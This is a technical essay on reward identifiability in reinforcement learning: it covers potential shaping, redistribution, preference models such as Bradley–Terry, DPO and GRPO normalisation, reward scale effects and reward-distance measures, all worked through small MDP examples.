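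What changes to r, then, add the same constant to the expected return of every policy? For each state, the discounted number of visits equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into it. This holds whatever the policy does. Shaping with Φ multiplies the moves into s by γΦ(s) and the visits to s by −Φ(s), and the sum is always −μ(s)Φ(s). Added over all states, this gives

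J'(π) = J(π) − Σₛ μ(s)Φ(s).

Skalse and Abate show by counting dimensions that no other changes to the reward function preserve the preferences. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the frequencies vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions and the expected rewards in |S||A|. The difference is |S| dimensions, one for each value of Φ.

Raising the reward for leaving b from 10 to 100 keeps the order of policies in the Safe and Risky problem, though it doesn't look like scaling, shaping or redistribution. It is a combination of all three:

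1. Multiply every reward by 46. Leaving a, b and c now pays 184, 460 and 0.
2. Shape with Φ(s₀) = 90, Φ(a) = 180, Φ(b) = 360 and Φ(c) = 0. Leaving a, b and c now pays 4, 100 and 0, and entering them pays 0, 90 and −90.
3. Risky leads to b or c with equal probability, so its expected reward on the first step is 0. Redistribute the 90 and −90 so that both are 0.

The result is the altered reward function. The expected return of Safe stays at 46 × 2 − 90 = 2, and that of Risky rises from 2.5 to 46 × 2.5 − 90 = 25.

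### Why the start matters for trajectories but not for policies

Potential shaping keeps the order of policies for any Φ, because a policy has no influence on where it starts. It keeps preferences over trajectories only if Φ is the same at every initial state. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent begins in s₀ or in a new state d, where its only move gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Setting Φ(d) = −4 raises that reward to 5. The expected return of every policy rises by ½ × 4 = 2, so their order stays the same.

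A lottery over trajectories can put any probability on d. Before the change, the trajectory through a has a return of 2 and is better than the trajectory from d, which has a return of 1. After the change, the trajectory from d has a return of 5 and is better. The two reward functions therefore represent different preferences, although no choice of policy in this MDP would reveal the difference.

The start distribution can still affect which of two policies ranks higher, but the three permitted changes do not depend on it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, two reward functions that order policies alike for one start distribution do so for all of them. (They assume, as before, that every state is reachable.)

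### Cardinal information in the policy order

If Safe and Risky are the only actions, we can learn only from the policy order that taking Risky more often is better. If we add a third action, Quit, which leads straight to the absorbing state with a reward of 0, the expected returns of Risky, Safe and Quit are 2.5, 2 and 0. A policy that takes Risky with probability 0.8 and Quit otherwise also has an expected return of 2, so it ties with Safe. This tie fixes the ratio of the Safe–Quit difference to the Risky–Quit difference at 0.8, because randomised policies act as the gambles needed to construct a utility.

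With a reward of 100 for leaving b, the order is no longer preserved. Risky then has an expected return of 25, and the policy that ties with Safe takes Risky with probability 0.08. How a reward function orders policies depends on the actions available to the agent, so adding an action can make two equivalent reward functions no longer equivalent.

Even with Quit, the policy order doesn't determine how good b is compared with c. The earlier change that added 3 to the reward for entering b and subtracted 3 from the reward for entering c is an S'-redistribution, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return. But after the change, a gamble between b and c must give b with probability 5/11, instead of 2/5, to be as good as getting a for certain.

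Skalse and Abate (2024) give a procedure for deciding whether two reward functions order policies alike. It takes any policy, computes its value function V, and replaces the reward for each state and action with the expected value of R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'). This removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. The procedure then divides the result by its overall size to remove differences in scale. With Risky as the chosen policy, the first step gives 0 for Risky, −0.5 for Safe and −2.5 for Quit under the original rewards, and 0 for every later move. Under the altered rewards it gives 0, −23 and −25. No multiplier turns one list into the other, so the policy orders differ. After the division, the distance between two results is 0 exactly when the policy orders agree. This distance also gives an upper bound on how much an agent can lose, measured by one reward function, when it optimises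 the other.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

S'-redistribution keeps expected rewards the same only for particular transition probabilities. If the chance of reaching b by Risky falls from 1/2 to 3/10, adding x to the reward for entering b and subtracting x from the reward for entering c changes the expected reward of Risky by 0.3x − 0.7x = −0.4x. Choosing x can make this change any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function and two sets of transition probabilities, an S'-redistribution under the first set can produce any expected rewards under the second, wherever the two sets differ. A reward function inferred from behaviour in a simulator may therefore give no guidance in the real environment, even if the simulator is only slightly wrong. Their result applies only to rewards that depend on the successor state.

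Potential shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that if nothing is known about the dynamics, it is the only term one can add to any reward function without changing the optimal policies. A designer usually knows something about the dynamics, for instance that a robot in a grid can't jump to the far corner, but Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't permit other additions. Suppose the designer knows only which transitions are impossible, and that any two successors of a state can be reached from it by different actions. Bounded potential shaping is then still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

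### Sharing only the best policies

Many applications need only an optimal policy, and far more reward functions agree on that. According to Skalse and colleagues, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ from states to numbers meets two conditions. For each action that is optimal in a state s under R₁, the expected reward under R₂ plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action in s, this sum is less than Ψ(s). Ψ(s) is then the optimal value of s under R₂.

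In the problem with Quit, let Ψ be 1 at s₀ and 0 everywhere else. Risky must then have an expected reward of 1 on the first step, and all later rewards are 0. Safe and Quit may have any rewards below 1, such as −1,000 for Safe and 0.999 for Quit. With these rewards, Risky is still the only optimal choice, but Quit is now the close second, whereas Safe was under the original rewards. The optimal policy doesn't determine how much worse the other two actions are than Risky, or which of them is better.

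An observer who sees one optimal policy may know even less. If the agent might have been indifferent between the actions it took and those it didn't, a reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with any behavior. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability.

### Policies with an entropy bonus

Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, often assumes that the agent is not perfectly optimal. In a common model the agent maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The optimal policy then takes action a in state s with probability

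p(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and continuing optimally, V(s) is the value of the state, and both values include the entropy bonus for later choices.

Such a policy contains much more information than an ordinary optimal one, because the probability of each action depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. With β = 1, an agent in the original Safe and Risky problem takes Risky with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. Doubling the rewards doubles the gap between the two actions and raises the probability to about 73%. The scale of the rewards therefore affects the agent's behaviour, even though it has no effect on the policy order.

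Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a fixed β and a finite horizon, the distribution of trajectories under the optimal policy determines the reward, including its scale, up to potential shaping and changes on states and actions that occur with probability 0. Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar result for finite MDPs with an infinite horizon, where S'-redistribution is also possible because rewards may depend on the successor state. The 2026 result extends earlier work on finite state spaces to continuous ones, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

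The core of the argument is short. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting has no discount, and its rewards depend on the state, the action and the time step. Taking logarithms in the formula for p gives

β log p(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s).

The right-hand side is the reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. An observer who knows the policy and β can therefore use β log p(a|s) as one suitable reward function. In the example, this is −0.47 for Risky, −0.97 for Safe and 0 for the forced moves that follow. The rewards for Risky and Safe differ by 0.5, as do their original expected returns of 2.5 and 2.

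The multiplier disappears only because the observer knows β. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged, so if β is unknown, behaviour determines the rewards only relative to β. The inferred size of the rewards also depends on the assumption that the agent chooses by this formula, and Skalse and Abate note that human behaviour differs measurably from the standard models.

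## What rankings and noisy comparisons of trajectories reveal

The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction derives utilities from an agent's choices between gambles. People who train agents from human judgements seldom collect such choices, and usually show someone two trajectories, or two pieces of text, and ask which is better. These ordinal answers can also carry cardinal information, about how much better one option is than the other, either because a return is a sum over many steps or because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

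### Using time instead of chance

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rewards R(s,a) that depend only on the state and the action. They take all infinite sequences of state-action pairs, including those that the environment makes impossible. Suppose two reward functions rank all these sequences in the same way, and γ is at least 0.5. Their Theorem 2 then shows that the returns are positive affine transformations of each other:

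G₁ = mG₂ − k, with m > 0.

The rewards follow from the returns. A sequence that repeats one pair (s,a) forever has a return of R(s,a)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R(s,a)/(1 − γ). Putting this into the equation gives

R₁(s,a) = mR₂(s,a) − k(1 − γ).

These rewards have one free unit and one free zero, like a utility. Each state no longer has its own free zero, because any state can come first in one of the sequences. A potential must therefore have the same value k in every state, and shaping with it only adds γk − k to every reward.

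In the running example, where γ is 1/2, a ranking of sequences can give the same information as preferences between lotteries. The moves out of a, b and c have rewards of 4, 10 and 0. Repeating the move out of a forever would give 4 × 2 = 8. Now take the moves out of c, b, b and c, in that order, and repeat the pattern forever. One round gives 0 + 5 + 2.5 + 0 = 7.5, and each later round counts 1/16 as much as the one before, so the total is 7.5 × 16/15 = 8, and the two sequences tie. The move out of b has 2/5 of the discounted weight in the second sequence, so the tie gives the same information as indifference between a for certain and a 2/5 chance of b, otherwise c. If the reward for leaving b were 100, the second sequence would be worth 80 and would rank above the first.

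The same method works in general. In a sequence made only of the best and worst pairs, the best pair has some share p of the discounted weight. Skalse and Abate show that p can take any value from 0 to 1 when γ is at least 0.5. Any other pair, repeated forever, therefore ties with one of these sequences, so its reward must lie a fraction p of the way from the worst reward to the best. Two reward functions with the same ranking have the same ties, so they give the same p for every pair and can differ only in unit and zero point.

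Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but it needs some lower limit. Suppose γ is 0.2 and three pairs have rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. All later steps together weigh a quarter as much as the present one, so the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which is better. Changing 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the whole ranking, even though no change of unit and zero turns the old rewards into the new ones. The limit hardly matters in practice because γ is typically 0.9 or more.

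Gérard Debreu proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1960. Suppose someone ranks bundles of at least three goods that matter to them, and the ranking of two bundles never depends on the goods whose amounts are the same in both. Under some continuity conditions, the ranking can be represented by a sum of utility functions, one for each good. These functions are unique up to a common multiplier and a separate additive constant for each good. Trade-offs between goods measure differences in utility, just as trade-offs between time steps in a trajectory measure differences in reward. Debreu's theorem requires goods that vary continuously, but an MDP may offer only a few moves at each step, so the fine gradations in value have to come from the infinite length of the sequences. Rewards have only one free additive constant because the same function applies at every step.

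### Ranking only what can happen

Theorem 2 relies on judgements about impossible events, such as leaving b twice in the Safe and Risky problem. Each possible trajectory in that problem ends with a different move, so a designer can give it any return by changing the reward for that move. Rewards of 50, 8 and 0 for leaving b, a and c change the returns from 5, 2 and 0 to their squares, 25, 4 and 0. Rewards of 6, 4 and 0 change the original returns to 3, 2 and 0, which keeps the ranking of the trajectories but makes Safe the better policy.

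Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception for any tree-shaped environment. They consider it less relevant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new rewards would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different one. That is a good reason for a designer to consider all sequences, but it doesn't help someone learning a reward from recorded behaviour, because the recordings contain only sequences that can occur.

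Skalse and colleagues study what error-free rankings of possible behaviour reveal about the reward function. Their Theorem 3.11 shows that positive scaling, k-initial potential shaping and changes on unreachable transitions preserve the ranking of infinite trajectories from initial states. In some MDPs, such as the Safe and Risky problem, other changes also preserve it, and the paper leaves open exactly which changes do so in general. If every state can come first and can follow every action, then every sequence is possible, and Theorem 2 identifies exactly which changes preserve the ranking for rewards on state-action pairs.

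Theorem 3.10 concerns fragments, which may start in any state and have any finite length, including zero. Rewards on impossible transitions do not affect how fragments are ranked. For possible transitions, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant always preserves the ranking. Any change that preserves the ranking must keep the rewards of single transitions in the same order. It must also keep zero rewards at zero, because any transition can be compared with the empty fragment, whose return is 0.

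How much freedom remains between these limits depends on the MDP. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, so the ranking determines the rewards up to a positive scale factor. Suppose instead that there are only two states besides the absorbing one, and every action in them leads straight to it, with a reward of 4 from one state and 10 from the other. Any two positive rewards in the same order give the same ranking.

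The Safe and Risky problem falls in between. Its fragments have returns of 0, 2, 4, 5 and 10. Going from s₀ through b gives 5, which is more than the 4 for starting in a and leaving it, so the reward for leaving b must be more than twice the reward for leaving a. Rewards of 10 and 100 for leaving b both satisfy this, but they favour different actions when the chance of reaching b by Risky falls to 3/10. An agent therefore could not determine which action to choose there, even from a complete and error-free ranking.

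### How mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Real comparisons contain errors. A common model assumes that errors are more frequent when the returns are close, and that someone prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

P = exp(G(τ₁)/T) / [exp(G(τ₁)/T) + exp(G(τ₂)/T)].

The temperature T sets the amount of noise. Reinforcement learning researchers speak of Boltzmann noise, and statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Solving it for the returns gives

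G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = T log[P/(1 − P)].

Suppose T is 1, and someone prefers b to a in 95.3% of comparisons and a to c in 88.1%. The odds are about 20 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 3 and 2. The trajectory through b therefore has a return 3 higher than the trajectory through a, which has a return 2 higher than the trajectory through c. This again puts a 2/5 of the way from c to b, this time without using lotteries.

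If trajectory b has a higher return than trajectory a, a person who never made mistakes would choose b every time, whether its return was 5 or 50. Noisy comparisons are more informative because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference in return. They also reveal the ranking, since people choose the better trajectory more than half the time.

Given unlimited comparisons and a known temperature, Skalse and colleagues prove two exact results:

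- Comparisons of possible trajectories from initial states determine the rewards up to k-initial potential shaping and changes on unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.9). Preferences over lotteries also leave the scale free, but here the temperature fixes it.
- Comparisons of possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly (Theorem 3.8).

The second result comes from comparing a single transition with the empty fragment. If someone prefers leaving a to the empty fragment in 98.2% of cases, the reward for leaving a is log(0.982/0.018) = 4. Potential shaping now changes the choice probabilities. Setting Φ(a) = 2 makes the reward for moving from s₀ to a equal to 1, which raises the probability of preferring that move to the empty fragment from 50% to 73%. This inference assumes that people count only the reward inside a fragment. Someone who likes a fragment that ends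 in b because a reward of 10 comes next violates that assumption.

The results also depend on the form of the noise. If a labeller pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the difference, the formula would give log 9, or about 2.2, for b over a, for a over c and for b over c. The first two values should add up to the third, so in this case the data would show that the model is wrong.

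Other failures are harder to detect. When comparing trajectories, someone might make mistakes as if the returns of b, a and c were 3, 2 and 0, but choose between gambles as if they were 5, 2 and 0. Their comparisons would fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and place trajectory a two thirds of the way from c to b, while their gambles would place it two fifths of the way. How easily people tell two options apart need not match how they gamble on them, and we can't tell from the comparisons whether it does.

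The logistic shape of the curve is a further assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, in which each option has an uncertain score and the option with the higher score is preferred. The derivation requires the difference between the two scores to follow a logistic distribution. Under that assumption, the difference indicated by a preference rate of 99.995% is five times as large as that indicated by a rate of 88.1%. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is only about 3.3.

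If T is unknown, the data determine only ratios of differences and not their scale, as with an unknown β in the entropy model. Even estimating the ratios requires T to be the same for every pair, which fails if people take more care over some comparisons than others. Large differences also take a great deal of data to estimate. At T = 1, a difference of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a thousand comparisons would probably include no reversals.

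### A free shift for every prompt

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model to learn rewards from human feedback. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score, r(x,y), for a response y. Training sets T to 1 and adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

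In MDP terms, the prompt is the initial state and the response is the rest of the trajectory. In Theorem 3.9, all initial states share one free constant because the comparisons include pairs of trajectories with different initial states. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, and they also lead to the same trained model. Training maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The best policy is

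π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues can therefore leave it out and fit the policy to the labellers' choices without training a separate reward model.

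Scores of 3 and 1 for two answers mean the same as scores of 103 and 101. If the best answer to one prompt scores 3 and the best answer to another scores 8, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

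### Do score differences measure importance?

The unit of reward has to be the same for every prompt, because training a model to do better on some prompts can make it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. To make good trade-offs between prompts, a developer needs to know how much each improvement matters.

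Whitfill and Slocum treat a developer's preference between whole models as a von Neumann–Morgenstern preference. A model's utility is the sum of r(x,y) over all prompts x and responses y, weighted by the probability that the model gives each response. They prove that r is unique up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. Changing these constants therefore doesn't affect the preference between models, but using a different multiplier for each prompt could.

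They also prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal comparisons alone. Suppose one model does better on a medical prompt and another does better on a prompt about style. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the worse choice for one of them.

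This proof assumes error-free comparisons, so it doesn't rule out learning the sizes of differences from noise. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that separately. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns the two improvements about the same difference in reward, though the medical one matters far more. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair, so they don't directly show how often people prefer one response to the other. A reward model can estimate these frequencies by pooling similar pairs, but this doesn't solve the spelling problem, because the frequencies themselves are misleading. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) similarly objects that the standard training loss treats all pairs alike, regardless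 of how much the two responses differ in quality.

As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The amounts were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise within a single comparison, whereas their distribution pools many pairs with different true gaps in value between the two responses.

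A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for choices alone. In a realistic training run, the amounts method produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the choices method 51.1%. Weighting each case by its amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The amounts seem to contain information about priorities that the choices lack.

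The labellers only stated what they would pay, and using these amounts to measure value assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as another method to try. A labeller could choose between correcting the spelling for certain and a small chance of correcting the medical advice. If the labeller found the two options equally good when that chance was 1 in 100, correcting the medical advice would be worth a hundred times as much as correcting the spelling.

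## What reward magnitudes and differences mean

If a labeller's choices between lotteries show that correcting medical advice is worth a hundred times as much as correcting spelling, that ratio is the same on every scale that fits the choices. Scaling and potential shaping provide a test for other statements about rewards, such as that one action earns more than another or that a reward of −1 is a punishment. Both leave the agent's preferences unchanged, so if either can make a true statement false, the statement is not about what the agent prefers.

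Reading rewards directly can be misleading. In the Safe and Risky problem with Φ(a) = 2, Risky is still better than Safe, by 2.5 to 2, even though Safe gives a reward of 1 on the first step and Risky gives 0.

### Testing statements about rewards

The examples in the table use the original rewards, and the last one also assumes that the agent can take Quit.

| Quantity | Example | After multiplying by m | After potential shaping | About preferences? |
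|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a reward | Leaving a pays more than 0 | Same | Can change | No |
| Zero reward | Leaving c pays 0 | Same | Can change | No |
| Ratio of two rewards | Leaving b pays 2.5 times as much as leaving a | Same | Can change | No |
| Difference of two one-step rewards | Leaving b pays 6 more than leaving a | Multiplied by m | Can change, even in sign | No, with one exception |
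| Value compared across states | V(b) is 6 more than V(a) | Multiplied by m | Can change, even in sign | No |
| Advantage of an action | Safe is 0.5 worse than Risky | Multiplied by m | Same | Yes, up to the unit |
| Ratio of return differences from one start | b exceeds a by 1.5 times as much as a exceeds c | Same | Same | Yes |
| Regret as a share of the best-to-worst range | Safe loses 20% of the range | Same | Same | Yes |

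The reward for leaving a becomes −2 if Φ(a) = 6 and 0 if Φ(a) = 4, which settles the first two rows. The other rows need a line of proof each:

- One-step differences: for a move from s to s' and a move from t to t', shaping changes the difference in reward by γ[Φ(s') − Φ(t')] − [Φ(s) − Φ(t)]. This is 0 for every Φ only if both moves start in the same state and either end in the same state or both end the task. If two roads lead from one town to the next and one has a toll of 3, the difference of 3 does describe a preference.
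- Ratios of rewards: with Φ(a) = 2, leaving b pays 10 and leaving a pays 2, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to 5.
- Values: shaping turns V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s), so V(b) − V(a) changes by Φ(a) − Φ(b). With Φ(b) = 8, V(b) falls from 10 to 2, which is below V(a) = 4, but entering b now pays 4 and the return through b is still 5.
- Advantages: the advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), its value minus the value of following the policy, and shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both terms.
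- Return differences: shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return that starts in s₀, so it cancels in each difference, and m cancels in the ratio.
- Regret: shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, Σₛ μ(s)Φ(s), so the gap to the best policy and the gap between best and worst both stay the same. Scaling multiplies both gaps by m.

If only the order of policies matters, S'-redistribution is also harmless, so the seventh row no longer passes. Moving 3 units of reward from entering c to entering b, as in the earlier example, lowers the ratio of the two gaps from 1.5 to 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that S'-redistributions are exactly the reward changes that keep every Q-value the same, so advantages and regret still pass.

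The share in the last row depends on which actions are available. If the agent could also crash, with a return of −97.5, the range of returns would grow from 2.5 to 100. Safe's regret would then drop from 20% to 0.5% of the range, although Safe would still be 0.5 worse than Risky. Regret percentages are therefore hard to compare across environments.

The whole table also assumes a fixed discount factor. If Φ(a) = −10, the reward is −5 for entering a and 14 for leaving it, which gives the usual return of 2 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.6, Safe has a return of −5 + 0.6 × 14 = 3.4 and Risky only 3, while the original rewards would still favour Risky by 3 to 2.4. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this effect to show that someone who infers a reward function with the wrong discount factor, however small the error, may end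 up with one that is nearly unrelated to the true one, because a large enough potential can magnify any mismatch.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, since

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

With γ = 0.9 and c = −1, Φ is 10 and every return falls by 10. Rewards that were between 0 and 1 are now between −1 and 0, but the agent's preferences don't change.

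In a task that ends, a constant added to every reward changes the total more on a longer route, because it is added at more steps. Suppose there is no discounting, and a one-step route gives a reward of 1 while a two-step route gives 0 and then 1.5.

| Added to each reward | Total for one step | Total for two steps | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Two steps |
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | One step |
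| +1 | 2 | 3.5 | Two steps |

The totals are 1 + c and 1.5 + 2c, so the choice reverses whenever c is below −0.5. A positive constant can instead favor routes that are needlessly long. If c is 1, a pointless four-step route that previously earned no reward has a total of 4 and beats both. Shaping can't produce this constant, because when γ is 1 a constant potential adds Φ − Φ = 0. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a constant shift would make the values diverge in an undiscounted task that never ends.

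Even with discounting, adding a constant c to every reward can change which route is better if some routes end sooner than others. If we subtract 6 from every reward in the problem with Quit but leave the absorbing state at 0, Quit takes one step and has a return of −6. Risky takes two steps and has an expected return of 2.5 − 6 − ½ × 6 = −6.5, so Quit is now better. To keep the preferences the same, the last step of each route would have to add c/(1 − γ) = −12 instead of −6, as if the penalty went on forever. The returns would then be −12 for Quit and −9.5 for Risky.

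A penalty of 1 per step in such a task is part of the goal, because it makes finishing a step sooner worth 1 unit of reward. The penalty makes no difference only if every route has the same length.

### Where the scale affects learning

Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes no preference, but it can change what an agent learns. Suppose the agent takes Risky with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at θ = 0, where q is 1/2. REINFORCE, a basic learning rule, tries an action, observes the return G and adds

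step size × G × (slope of the log-probability of that action)

to θ. For Safe the slope is −q. If the step size is 1 and the agent happens to try Safe first, θ changes by 2 × (−½) = −1, and the probability of Risky drops to 27%. With rewards a hundred times as large, θ changes by −100, and the agent will practically never try Risky again. Dividing the step size by 100 would cancel the effect exactly.

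Shaping also affects this rule. With Φ(s₀) = 2.25, the return of Safe is −0.25, so trying Safe first raises the probability of Risky to 53%. Averaged over both actions, the first update is +0.125 with or without shaping, but it varies much less with shaping.

Some algorithms alter the rewards before learning from them. The original deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *Access Probability Optimization in RACH* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to mobile networks, explains that limiting rewards helps a single algorithm with fixed settings learn many different tasks. In the running example, clipping turns the rewards of 4, 10 and 0 into 1, 1 and 0. Safe then has an expected return of 0.5 and Risky of 0.25, so the agent learns the wrong action. If the designer first divides all rewards by 10, clipping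 has no effect and Risky stays better. The choice of unit, which is arbitrary without clipping, can therefore change which action the agent learns when rewards are clipped at a fixed number.

An entropy bonus has a similar effect, because the agent adds reward to a quantity with its own unit. Doubling the rewards therefore made such an agent take Risky more often. An observer who assumes the wrong weight for the bonus still ranks policies correctly, since the mistake only rescales the inferred rewards.

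The penalty for moving away from a reference model works the same way in the training of language models. Suppose the reference model chooses between two responses and gives the better one 1% of the time, and that response scores 2 points more. If the penalty's weight β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by e² and gives the better response about 7% of the time. If all scores are three times as large, it multiplies the odds by e⁶ and gives the better response about 80% of the time. Tripling the scores has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by 3, so a value of β that worked with one reward model may be far too small or too large for another.

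### Measured effects of reward scale

In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent based on a later version of DQN adjusts a setting of an evolutionary algorithm while it searches for a string of n ones. Dividing the reward by n leaves the preferences for any given n unchanged, but at n = 100 it raised the hitting rate, a measure of how often the agent found good policies, from 0.05 to 0.29. The best policies came early in training, and the benefit was slight at n = 200 and n = 300. On the same problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports no clear advantage from combining this division with an adaptive shift of the rewards, and the average running time was marginally worse than with the shift alone.

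Many language-model developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards. *RRC* (2026) varied a reward-scaling factor from 0.05 to 10 in this kind of training and found that performance was stable from 0.05 to 0.5 and declined gradually above 1. It attributes the stability to normalisation and the decline to amplified noise. But if the factor multiplied the whole reward and the normalisation were exact, changing the factor would have no effect. The decline suggests that the factor also changed the balance between the scaled reward and something else in the training.

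Dividing by the standard deviation for each prompt gives every prompt its own multiplier, so it isn't a harmless change of unit. Suppose two answers to a spelling prompt score 1 and 0, and two answers to a medical prompt score 100 and 0. After subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both pairs become 1 and −1. If the original scores reflected which prompt matters more, training would lose that information.

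Researchers also use "reward scale" to mean the weight of one part of the reward relative to another. In *ToolRL* (2025), language models learning to use software tools receive one reward for correctness and another for the right format. Giving both rewards the same maximum, instead of a higher one for correctness, slightly lowered accuracy for most of the models. Changing the relative weight changes how much correctness a model should give up for better formatting, so it changes the goal as well as the learning process.

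One way to report an algorithm's sensitivity to reward scale is to give the range of scales at which it works. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes such a test with seven reward scales and 1,008 training runs. The test counts a scale as usable if the score reaches a threshold, compares thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gives the width of the usable range in powers of ten.

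### Comparing two agents or two reward models

Two agents' utilities have no common unit or zero, and their rewards also depend on a number that can be chosen freely for each state. Suppose one agent has the original rewards of the Safe and Risky problem, and a second has rewards ten times as large, with 100 subtracted on the first step. The second agent's returns for a, b and c are −80, −50 and −100, but it has exactly the same preferences as the first. We can't conclude that it is worse off because its returns are all negative, or that it cares more about reaching b because the gaps between them are larger.

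Averaging the raw scores of two reward models raises the same problem, because the model with the larger scale has more influence on the result. Suppose one model gives answers x and y scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 40 and 60. The average is 21.5 for x and 30.5 for y, so y appears better. If we divide the second model's scores by 10, both averages are 3.5.

The units of two reward models are comparable in one sense if developers fitted both models to labellers' choices with a temperature of 1. If one answer then scores 2 points higher than another answer to the same prompt, either model predicts that labellers will prefer it 88% of the time. This lets us compare predictions about labellers, but not how much the choice between the answers matters. Only differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't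 change the predictions.

### Normalised distances between reward functions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that the size of the difference between two reward functions is not a reliable measure of how differently they order policies. Multiplying rewards of 4, 10 and 0 by 100 gives 400, 1,000 and 0, which are far from the original values but order policies identically. Negating rewards of 0.004, 0.01 and 0 changes each by at most 0.02 but reverses the ordering of policies.

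Testing the policy an agent learns from a reward function can also miss errors in that function. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly.

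The first step removes potential shaping by replacing R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S and S' are independent random states from one distribution and A is a random action. If someone shapes R with Φ, the four terms change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s'),
- Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')],
- γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S')].

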